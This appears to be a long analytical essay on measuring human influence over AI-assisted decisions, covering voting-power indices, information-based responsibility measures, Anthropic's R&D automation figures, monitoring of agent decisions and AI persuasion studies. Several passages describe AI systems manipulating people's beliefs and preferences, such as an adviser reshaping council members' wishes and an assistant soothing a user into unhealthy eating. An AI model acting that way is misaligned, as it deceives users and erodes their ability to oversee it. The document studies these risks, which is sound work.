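The council's adviser is like an opinion leader without a vote. If the adviser is indifferent, ε = 0.5, and the members' preferences are independent and evenly split, changing one member's preference shifts the chance of a yes by 0.1875, and changing the recommendation shifts it by 0.6875. The four effects add up to 3 × 0.1875 + 0.6875 = 1.25 rather than 1, so the adviser's effect of 0.6875 does not mean it has 68.75% of the influence.

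The total also varies with reliance. It is 1.5 at ε = 0, where each member's effect is 0.5, and 1 at ε = 1, where only the adviser has any effect. The adviser therefore does not gain exactly as much influence as the members lose. Bovens and Beisbart describe a version of their measure that divides each effect by the total to give percentages. At ε = 0.5, the members would have 45% between them and the adviser 55%.

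The Shapley value gives a different split. The calculation starts with the three members wanting no and the adviser recommending no, then switches each of the four to yes, one at a time, in every possible order. On average, the adviser's switch raises the chance of a yes by 0.625 and each member's by 0.125, so the members' combined share is 37.5%.

### Measuring contributions in bits

A third way to get a percentage is to ask how much of the result an observer could have predicted from what the machine did. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share as

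Human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the final action and Y is everything the automated part of the system did. H(Z) is the observer's uncertainty about the action, in bits, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows Y. Douer and Meyer object that 1/(1 + k) applies to a single outcome after it is known, whereas people designing a system want to know how much its operators will contribute on average.

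Their main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, while a human operator makes the final decision. Suppose the system classifies half of all objects as targets and the operator follows each kind of classification 95% of the time. The human share is then 29%. If she follows them 99% of the time, her share falls to 8%, although she can still overrule the system every time. The result is the same whether the weapon waits for her permission or fires unless she stops it.

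An operator can be careful and still have a low share. In the model, she sees something the system can't, such as an object's shape when the system has only radar, and combines it with the system's information as well as anyone could. The better the system's information is compared with hers, the more often she should agree with the system. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can mislead, because the human's contribution is often small even when she has major duties.

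The same researchers later tested the model in two laboratory experiments, in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying accuracy. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people contributed and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better system, who relied on it too little and so contributed more than they should have.

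The formula gives odd results when people don't behave so sensibly. An operator who ignored the system and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, because no one could predict her choice from the system's classification. An operator who always did the opposite of what it recommended would have a share of 0. The council's members would also have a share of 0 if they never listened to a faithful adviser, since its recommendations would still match every decision. The model also assumes that the relationship between human and machine stays constant, which isn't true if people rely on the machine more as they use it.

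*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie et al., 2024) divides the information that a person's input and the finished text have in common by all the information in the text. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of producing a certain letter if the prompt is unknown, and a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance given the prompt. The letter contains 100 bits of information and the prompt accounts for 60 of them, so the human contribution is 60%.

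This measure seems sensible for a writer who wants to know how much of an essay is hers, but less so for decisions. The museum director's short instruction accounts for little of the plan's wording, and the finance officer's approval accounts for none, even though that approval closed the museum. The measure also depends on how much the software's output varies. If a system always produced the same poem from the same prompt, a person who typed only "poem" would get all the credit.

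These methods disagree widely about the council at ε = 0.5 with an indifferent adviser.

| Method | Share of the three members together |
|---|---|
| Each effect divided by the total of all four | 45% |
| Shapley value | 37.5% |
| Douer and Meyer's formula | 63% |
| Xie and colleagues' formula, with the members' preferences as the input | 8% |

Douer and Meyer's formula gives the members 63% because it credits them with everything the recommendation doesn't explain. Only 20 of those percentage points come from what the members want. The other 43 come from chance, in whether each member happens to follow the advice that day. The last figure is lower than 20% because it measures how much someone who had not seen the recommendation could learn from the members' preferences.

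A headline could therefore report that humans have anything from 8% to 63% of the influence over the same council. Publishing the four effects without dividing them up would be more informative.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published an attempt to measure how much of its research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February.

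The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI does the work with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it leads and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and Anthropic says none of the areas it measured has reached AL5.

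Anthropic had its own models produce the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Ratings that always slightly overstated Claude's role would still show a trend. But if the rating model or people's record-keeping habits changed between February and August, part of the rise might not be real.

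Outsiders can't easily check what companies say about how much of their AI research and development is automated. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could rate a sample of the work by hand and compare their results with the company's.

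Even perfect ratings would only show how the work was divided, which can differ from how much influence people and AI each had. A rating of "leads" doesn't record who chose the task and why, whether people would have got the same result themselves, or whether the supervisor understood the work. Claude could lead every task in a project whose aims came entirely from people, or lead only a few tasks that determined what everyone else worked on. According to Envisioning, Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks has categories for deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A separate figure for deciding would be more informative about human influence than the overall 26%.

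A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, comes closer to estimating what would have happened without AI. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that using AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without that extra help would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before October 2025, or 38% slower than it actually was.

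Without people, progress would presumably have nearly stopped. In ETV Bharat's report on the study (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The effects of removing AI and of removing people therefore add up to well over 100%, like the effects on the council, and neither is close to 26%.

METR's figures are very uncertain. METR estimates a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know exactly how much. Asking employees is unlikely to settle the question. In informal Slack polls, some thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but a person can work much faster without speeding up the whole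 company by as much.

### Whether a carried-out instruction is human influence

If Claude does exactly what a researcher asked, there is a good case for counting the result as the researcher's influence. It happened because she wanted it, and would have been different if she had wanted something else. The law often treats human agents this way. If a client authorises someone to buy a house for her and he does, she has bought the house, even if she never saw the contract.

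The case against is that instructions leave most things open. The director asked for £50,000 and never mentioned Mondays. Hundreds of plans fit her instruction, and the system chose one, perhaps based on preferences its developer had trained into it without anyone intending to affect museums. A republican would add that even if the system serves her faithfully today, she isn't protected if she couldn't tell when it stopped.

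An experiment could show how far each side is right. Researchers could give ten different instructions to each of ten AI systems and compare the hundred plans. If the amount saved depended on the instruction but the method of saving it depended on the system, the director would have influence over the museum's budget and the system would have influence over the museum's opening hours. This follows Dahl's advice to specify the scope of power, and researchers would not have to decide who influenced the plan as a whole. If all ten systems chose to close the museum on Mondays, researchers would also need to compare their plans with ones people had written without AI.

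The finance officer's influence is harder to see, because she changed nothing. Companies and governments often count overrides as evidence that a human is in control, but a low rate can mean good advice or careless checking, as with the doctors who rarely overrule their software. An officer who checks every draft and disagrees with 1% of them overrides 1%, the same rate as an officer who would disagree with half of them but checks only one in fifty.

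How often council members vote against their adviser doesn't measure how much they rely on it. If the adviser is faithful and the members never listen to it, each member votes against its recommendation 25% of the time, whenever she is in the minority. If the adviser is indifferent and ε = 0.5, the members rely on it, but each still votes against it 25% of the time. The decisions of the council as a whole are even more misleading, because the council that ignores its adviser never overrules it, while the one that relies on its adviser overrules it 16% of the time.

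Another difficulty is that people see few of the decisions in very large systems. Mint reports that Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, but these blocks were not human overrides. A separate monitor looked for problems afterwards and sent people about 50 cases a week, while the agents made over 200 million decisions a week. People may still have a lot of influence through the rules they set for the monitors. The number of cases they review doesn't measure that influence, because it would be the same if the monitor sent them the wrong 50.

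Planting mistakes would be more informative than counting overrides. Airports test their security screeners this way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. The museum could occasionally give its finance officer a plan with an obvious fault, such as closing on the busiest day of the week, and stop it from taking effect if she approved it. A company with thousands of agents could plant harmful actions among the real ones, then count how many reached a person and how many that person stopped.

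## Whose influence counts, from one person to humanity

Even if researchers could separate what people contribute from what AI systems contribute, they would still have to decide whose influence to measure. They could choose a single person, a trade union, a government department, a state or all of humanity. The choice matters because people who individually have almost no influence can have complete control together.

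### One vote among a million

Suppose 1,000,001 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. One person's vote changes the result only if the others split exactly 500,000 to 500,000. For a large number of voters, n, the probability of such a tie is about √(2/(πn)), or about 0.0008 here. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) calls this relationship the Penrose square root law. If the electorate grows a hundredfold, each vote becomes a tenth as likely to change the result. Any 500,001 of these people can always decide the result by voting the same way.

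Adding up the individual scores doesn't give the group's score. A million people who each score 0.0008 have a total of about 800, but a group that decides every question scores only 1. The total is so large because many voters can be decisive in the same election. About one such election in 630 would have a margin of a single vote, making all 500,001 people on the winning side decisive, and nobody would be decisive in the rest. The total is therefore the average number of decisive voters per election, which is a poor measure of how much they can do together.

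In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) found that large American and European elections are close much less often than the coin-toss model predicts. In their data, a vote's chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If forecasters expect a million voters to split evenly, but their forecasts have a standard deviation of five percentage points, one vote has a chance of about 0.000008 of deciding the result, a hundred times lower than under the coin-toss model.

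This affects how many votes each country should have in a body such as the Council of the European Union. If one country has 81 times as many people as another, the square root law gives it 9 times as many votes to make the citizens of both countries equally influential, while the finding of Gelman and colleagues implies it should get about 81 times as many. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) defends the square root law because it reflects people's freedom to vote as they like, and because a country's weight shouldn't depend on how its people voted in the past. That is a good reason to use the law when writing the rules, but someone measuring how much effective influence citizens have should still use the voting patterns.

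### Gaining influence by joining a bloc

People can increase their own influence in ways that reduce everyone else's. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) gives the example of nine voters who can form blocs. The members of a bloc vote among themselves first, then all vote for whichever side won. The table shows each person's chance of being decisive if everyone is equally likely to want yes or no.

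| Arrangement | Inside a bloc | Outside a bloc | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

If three of nine voters form a bloc, they gain influence at the expense of the other six. The six can recover some of their influence by forming two blocs, but everyone then has less than before any blocs formed. Gelman proves that no arrangement of blocs gives voters higher average influence than simple majority voting, as long as people vote independently and are equally likely to choose either side.

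Measuring only what all nine people could do together would miss this loss, because a unanimous group gets its way under every arrangement. Without blocs, any of the 126 possible groups of five can settle a question, but with a bloc of five, only the 81 groups that include at least three of its members can. If the bloc splits three to two, its majority of three can defeat the other six people.

### From a nurse to a state

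Suppose a hospital starts using an AI system to decide when patients can go home, and a nurse thinks it discharges them too early. Her own influence is the easiest to study. Researchers can ask what she wants, show her some faulty recommendations and see whether patients stay longer when she objects. They also need to consider other people's AI systems, since a doctor's AI assistant might fill the beds before she can object. Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's loss by comparing an assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in the same surroundings. Researchers could similarly compare how much influence the nurse has when the doctor uses the AI assistant and when a neutral substitute replaces it.

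The nurse may have no effect alone but belong to a union that can strike. Researchers could compare hospitals where the union opposed the system with similar ones where it didn't. The comparison would capture influence that no individual nurse has, but it would hide disagreements among nurses, since the union might get its way against the wishes of half its members.

A hospital keeps records of its budgets, approvals and overrides. These show what the hospital did, but often not which staff could have made it act differently, and rarely what patients wanted. Researchers can compare states' laws and reforms, but a government might have a lot of influence over hospitals while its citizens have very little over the government.

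Measuring the links between levels is one way to keep track of what each level hides. If a change in the nurses' wishes changes the union's position half the time, and a change in the union's position changes the hospital's policy one time in ten, the nurses' influence through the union is about 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This assumes the two links are independent and leaves out any influence the nurses have by other routes.

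Humanity has only one history, so at that level researchers have no second case to compare with the first.

### Institutions staffed partly by AI

The hospital's discharge system may make more decisions than its managers, so it is unclear whether the hospital's influence counts as human. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that society now has four kinds of actor: People, the State, Enterprises and some AI systems. They count something as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass or override it. An actor doesn't have to be conscious or have legal rights. Markets don't qualify, because their effects come from many participants' separate choices.

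Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues classify institutions that don't obviously belong to one of the four categories by factors such as who funds them and whom they answer to. A state-funded laboratory may count as part of the State, for example, and a private university as an Enterprise. If AI systems replaced every official in a benefits office, the office would presumably still count as part of the State. Classifying the office this way may help a court decide who is responsible for a mistake, but it would not help anyone notice that people had lost influence over benefits.

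Counting human staff doesn't reliably measure human influence, because a hundred clerks who approve whatever the software recommends may have less influence than one official who can rewrite its rules.

Two of the paper's British examples suggest a better test. In 2020, the government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and the government went back to teachers' assessments after a public outcry. The welfare department's fraud-detection system wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest the results. The department paused parts of the system after public criticism, but its logic remains in use.

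Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use the grading case to show how fragile trust in AI systems is. The case also shows that the public still had influence over an institution that had handed its decisions to software. By the paper's definition, the grading algorithm was hardly an actor, since people overrode it. Researchers could ask how much an institution's decisions would change if the people who run it, or the people it serves, wanted something else, instead of labelling the institution human or not. The answer may differ between the two groups.

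### Whether humanity can act

People often say that humanity chose to burn coal or is choosing to build AI. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) helps test whether such statements can be literally true. List and Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it has beliefs about the world, has goals, and can act on those goals in light of its beliefs. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd at a railway station does not.

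Meeting them requires more than adding up the members' views. Suppose the three-member council agrees to close the town's pool only if both its roof is dangerous and repairs would cost too much.

| Member | Is the roof dangerous? | Would repairs cost too much? | Should the pool close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

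Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. To be consistent, the council has to overrule most of its members on at least one question. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent needs some way to notice and resolve such conflicts, and that its views can differ from those of most members. Someone who measured influence by checking the council's decisions one at a time could therefore mistake an overruling made for consistency for a loss of influence.

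Humanity has no general procedure for settling on goals or resolving contradictions between them. Governments promise to cut emissions while they license new oil fields. A treaty such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol is probably the closest humanity has come to making a choice. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and it has phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But it is an agreement among governments on one narrow subject. By List and Pettit's standard, humanity as a whole is not choosing to build AI, although many companies and governments are.

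Researchers can still ask what would happen if people agreed. If everyone refused to supply AI companies with chips, electricity or labour, AI development would stop, so people have a lot of influence in this sense. But by Lovett and Pettit's reasoning about neighbours who might form a gang, eight billion people who could stop a technology by acting together don't yet have the power to stop it. A measure of humanity's influence needs to include how easily people can reach an agreement and carry it out, as well as what they could achieve by doing so.

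### Combining many people's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* avoids treating humanity as an agent. Heitzig and Potham start with each person's individual power, I, in bits, and combine everyone's into one figure:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Each person adds 2^(−ξI) to the sum, which works as a penalty for lack of power. The penalty is 1 for someone with 0 bits and gets closer to 0 as her power grows. The number ξ (xi), which has to be positive, determines how quickly the penalty shrinks. The minus sign means that larger penalties give a lower score. These are some results for ξ = 1:

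| People | Sum of penalties | P |
|---|---|---|
| One person with 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two people with 1 bit each | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 |
| Two people, one with 2 bits and one with 0 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | −0.32 |
| Three people with 1 bit each | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 | −0.58 |

As with individual power, Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms. The formula must treat everyone alike, and the score must rise if power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. Adding someone with unlimited power must leave the score unchanged, because the measure is meant to focus on people who lack power.

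The formula gives special protection to a person's last bit of choice. If everyone has 1 bit and one person loses hers, no gains to 2^ξ − 1 or fewer other people can make up for it. With ξ = 1, this protects her against gains to only one other person, and protecting her against gains to all eight billion others would require ξ to be about 33. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

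In the last row of the table, adding a third person lowers P from 0 to −0.58, although nobody lost any power. P falls by 1 each time the population doubles while each person's power stays the same. Heitzig and Potham suggest reading negative values as total disempowerment, and on that reading the drop makes sense, because there is one more person whose power is limited. The drop doesn't suit a measure of humanity's influence, since three people can usually do more together than two.

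It would also be a dangerous goal for an AI, which could raise P by discouraging births. Whether deaths could also raise P depends on whether the dead stay on the list with 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that applying their measure to very large populations is likely to raise problems of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people.

Dividing the sum of penalties by the number of people would remove the effect of population size. Groups of two and three people with 1 bit each would then both score 1. This average violates the axiom about people with unlimited power, because adding such a person would raise it. It also has the fault of falling when someone with less power than the others is born. But it seems better than the sum for following a country over time, because with the sum, ordinary population growth would look like a loss of influence.

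P also doesn't measure what people can do together. At ε = 0, each council member has 0.17 bits of power and the three as a group have 1 bit, yet P is −1.42. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could instead use the collective power of every possible group. Three people form 7 groups, but 33 people form more than eight billion, so researchers would have to choose which groups to include.

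To cover the future, Heitzig and Potham calculate P for each later moment and add up penalties for low values, giving less weight to more distant moments. They then average over the possible futures, with extra weight on those in which people have little power. Because they combine people before they combine moments, the result is the same whether one person rules permanently or the office rotates. If one of two people has 2 bits and the other has 0, P is −0.32 every year, whether they swap places annually or never.

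An alternative in their appendix first calculates each person's power over her lifetime, then combines the results across people. If ξ is 2, this alternative can rank taking turns above permanent rule. They prefer the original order partly because it gives a figure for each moment, which makes it easier to compare generations, or humans with AI.

### A ruler with an obedient adviser

A total can stay high when nearly everyone has lost their influence. Ten people with 3 bits each have 30 bits altogether, and so do a ruler with 30 bits and nine subjects with none. With ξ = 1, P is −0.32 for the first group and −3.17 for the second. Some people may still want a total because their main worry is that humans will lose influence to AI, and how people divide influence among themselves is an older problem.

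The same thing could happen on the council if one member, the chair, secretly gained control of the adviser, so that it always recommended what she wanted. In the table, a person's influence is how much the chance of a yes would change if she changed her mind, assuming the other two are equally likely to want yes or no.

| Reliance ε | Chair's influence | Influence of each other member | Chance that the other two get their way if both oppose her | Chance that a united council gets its way |
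|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At ε = 1, the AI does exactly what the chair tells it, and the other two council members have lost all their influence. A measure that only compared humans with AI would show no loss, because a human still determines every decision. The last column wouldn't show one either, because whenever the council is united, the chair wants what the others want.

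Someone who cares most about the worst-off could use a very large ξ, which makes P depend almost entirely on the person with the least power. That would expose the chair, but it would be of little use for a whole country. Newborn babies have almost no power in any society, so the score would hardly change whatever happened to everyone else. A more informative report would give the total, the number of people below a chosen level of power, and how many people would have to agree to overrule the most powerful person.

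### Future generations and who counts as human

The wishes of people who don't exist yet can't affect what happens now, so researchers can only estimate how much influence those people will have once they are alive. The estimate depends heavily on how much weight later years get. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, influence a century from now has less than a twentieth of the weight of influence today.

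Heitzig and Potham also describe a rule that would forbid an AI from doing anything expected to leave long-run human power worse than if the present generation's level continued for ever. Because P falls as the population grows, a doubling of the population over a century could break this rule even if everyone kept the same individual power.

People alive today can also increase their own influence by restricting what later generations may do. Such restrictions can sometimes benefit those generations too. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which removes an option from later voters but helps to protect their influence over everything else. A measure that only counted options would treat this ban like any other restriction.

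All these figures also depend on which people are counted. A researcher who studied only voters in the United States in 1910 would have left out most women, and might have concluded that nearly everyone had a say. Removing anyone from the list raises P, and removing people with no power raises it most. A government that reported its own score could improve it by leaving out prisoners or migrants, so someone else should draw up the list.

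Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about who counts as human, but don't try to settle them. If a person's mind could be copied into software, someone with enough computers could create thousands of copies. If the copies counted as human, each copy with any power would add to a total of individual power but lower P.

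## When the preferences themselves have been shaped

After researchers decide whose preferences to count, they still have to ask where those preferences came from. If a measure compares outcomes with people's preferences, people can get the highest score even when someone first shaped their preferences to match the outcomes. Lukes called shaping preferences in this way the supreme exercise of power, and most measures of influence would miss it.

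Suppose the council's adviser tosses a coin to choose its recommendation, as an indifferent adviser does, but now talks to each member before the vote. Each conversation has an independent 50% chance of leaving the member wanting whatever the adviser is about to recommend. The members then vote for what they want and ignore the recommendation. The table compares this council with one whose members keep their own wishes but have ε = 0.5.

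| | Members follow the adviser half the time | Adviser changes members' wishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match what most members want when they vote | 66% | 100% |
| Decisions that match what most members wanted before the advice | 66% | 66% |
| Responsiveness to a united council's wishes at the time of the vote | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adviser's power by Dahl's formula | 0.688 | 0.688 |

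The adviser has the same power over both councils, because each member votes the adviser's way three times in four. But a researcher who interviewed members after the votes would find people on the first council who had not got what they wanted, while most members of the second would be content. If the adviser changed everyone's wishes every time, the decisions would always match what members wanted when they voted, but they would match what most members had wanted earlier only half the time, which is no better than chance.

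The guarantee doesn't reveal the problem either, because members who vote for what they want can secure it whatever an adviser recommends. Oberman's model also leaves out advisers that change a person's goals.

### Voters who follow politicians

Voters tend to agree with the politicians they support. They may have chosen politicians who shared their views, or they may have adopted the views of politicians they already liked. In *Follow the Leader?*, Gabriel Lenz (2012) separated these explanations using surveys of the same people before and after campaigns, wars, disasters and economic booms and busts.

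Suppose a woman supports both a candidate and his pension plan in October. If she already liked the plan in spring but backed someone else, she may have switched to the candidate because of the plan. If she already backed him but disliked the plan, she probably came to support it because of him. Lenz found that even when an issue became very prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them on it. They often adopted the views of the politician they had already picked. They did judge politicians on performance, so they kept some influence over results even where they had little over policy.

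Gelineau's *Do Quebeckers Follow the Leader?* tested the idea on more than 50,000 responses from Quebec's 2012 and 2014 elections and also found that people's party preferences affected their views on policy. *Follow the (ISSUE) Leader?* (2019) notes that other scholars have criticised Lenz's work, so the question is still open. People can also hardly copy a position they don't know about. In an article for YouGov, Lenz reports a poll in which only about 60% of Americans knew that Obama and the Democrats were more pro-choice on abortion than Romney and the Republicans.

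If politicians first win people over to a policy and then enact it, the statistical link between preferences and policy counts some of the politicians' influence as the voters'. Not all of this influence is suspicious, because some voters may have learned something from the politicians. Kuipers, in *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, distinguishes voters who find a politician's reasons persuasive from voters who simply adopt the position. A survey that recorded only their opinions before and after would get the same answers from both groups.

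### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

An AI system could change people's wishes in private, one conversation at a time. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for this in *Who's in Charge?*, a paper published in January 2026. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by pressuring her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or it could distort her action by writing a public comment for her that doesn't reflect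 her views.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. For value judgments, asking the AI to say whether one is a good person counts as moderate, and telling it that one trusts only its ethical guidance counts as severe. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and another rated the rest. They covered 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

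| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential was much more common in some subjects than in others. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

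More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This test is easy to pass with only four levels, since a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The table is therefore more reliable for rough size than for small differences between rows.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found people acting on false beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100. In about 1 in 5,600, they found signs of distorted action, such as a user who had sent a message Claude wrote and then said "it wasn't me". They found no distorted value judgments in this sample, but the method could have missed them because it depended largely on users expressing regret in the same conversation, and someone whose values had shifted might have nothing to regret.

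Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in subjects can't explain the whole increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. As models improved, users may also have complained less about simple mistakes, which would make other conversations a larger share of the total.

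Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgments that did not reflect them, but stayed above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Satisfaction surveys could therefore make AI seem to serve people well even while it misled some of them. Training on such ratings could make this problem worse. But a standard preference model, which scores an AI's answers during training, neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers in a test on 360 invented prompts.

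*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar gap between what people perceive and what they do. An AI system argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it, regardless of the participant's own ranking. Participants noticed when it tailored its arguments to their circumstances, but their rankings still moved towards the AI's. The paper recommends reporting changes in people's decisions alongside their trust in the system. It also cites a study in which people rated models that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, although those models changed people's opinions least.

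*Who's in Charge?* has other limits. It covers one company's assistant, looks at each conversation separately, and has no comparison group of people who didn't use AI. It shows that some conversations carry a risk, but not how much influence anyone lost.

### How far one conversation moves people

Experiments can measure the change in preferences directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

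The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best could win £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Forty-three of them later returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | Extra points for the AI |
|---|---|---|
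| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by 7p.

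The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion, which makes it hard to call this teaching. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

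In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. One conversation evidently doesn't permanently change most people's opinions, but for a vote held the next morning, the initial 12.9-point effect would matter more than the later one.

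### Going back to earlier preferences

The simplest fix is to compare outcomes with what people wanted earlier. On the council whose adviser changes members' wishes, this lowers congruence from 100% to 66%, the same as on the council that relies on its adviser. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes a similar proposal for AI systems, which is to limit how far people's preferences may drift from a baseline.

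People rightly change their minds. A measure that held Americans to their opinions of 1950 would count the later growth in support for interracial marriage as a loss of influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines eight ways for an AI system to deal with changing preferences and finds a fault in each. Several of these faults also apply to measures of influence, although the paper is about choosing a goal for AI. For example, a therapy chatbot that served only its user's initial wishes might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

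An AI system can still influence people if it holds to their early preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even when he wanted to stop.

There may also be no definite earlier preference to return to. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the probabilities were the same. A baseline survey can therefore partly create the opinions it records. Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, so a researcher could hold only the values fixed and let the rest change. If someone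 has always valued health, a new diet would then not count as drift. But values also shift between generations, so this approach is more useful over five years than over fifty.

Another baseline is what people would have come to want without the AI. A researcher could estimate this with a comparison group that doesn't use it. This baseline allows for ordinary changes of mind, but treats every change the AI causes as suspect, including what a pupil learns from a good AI tutor. Politicians and advertisers have also influenced the comparison group's opinions. As AI spreads, it will become harder to find people whose friends, newspapers and employers don't use it.

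### Asking people whether they endorse the change

A second repair lets people decide which changes were legitimate. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to change only in ways that people endorse on reflection. Someone who took up running because a friend nagged her may be glad she did, but a gambler who learns that a casino designed its machines to keep her playing may wish she had never started.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case where this fails. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. If a researcher asks her afterwards, she sincerely approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start. Asking her in advance would catch the problem, but it would also rule out changes that people can't appreciate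 until they have gone through them, such as learning to love a kind of music.

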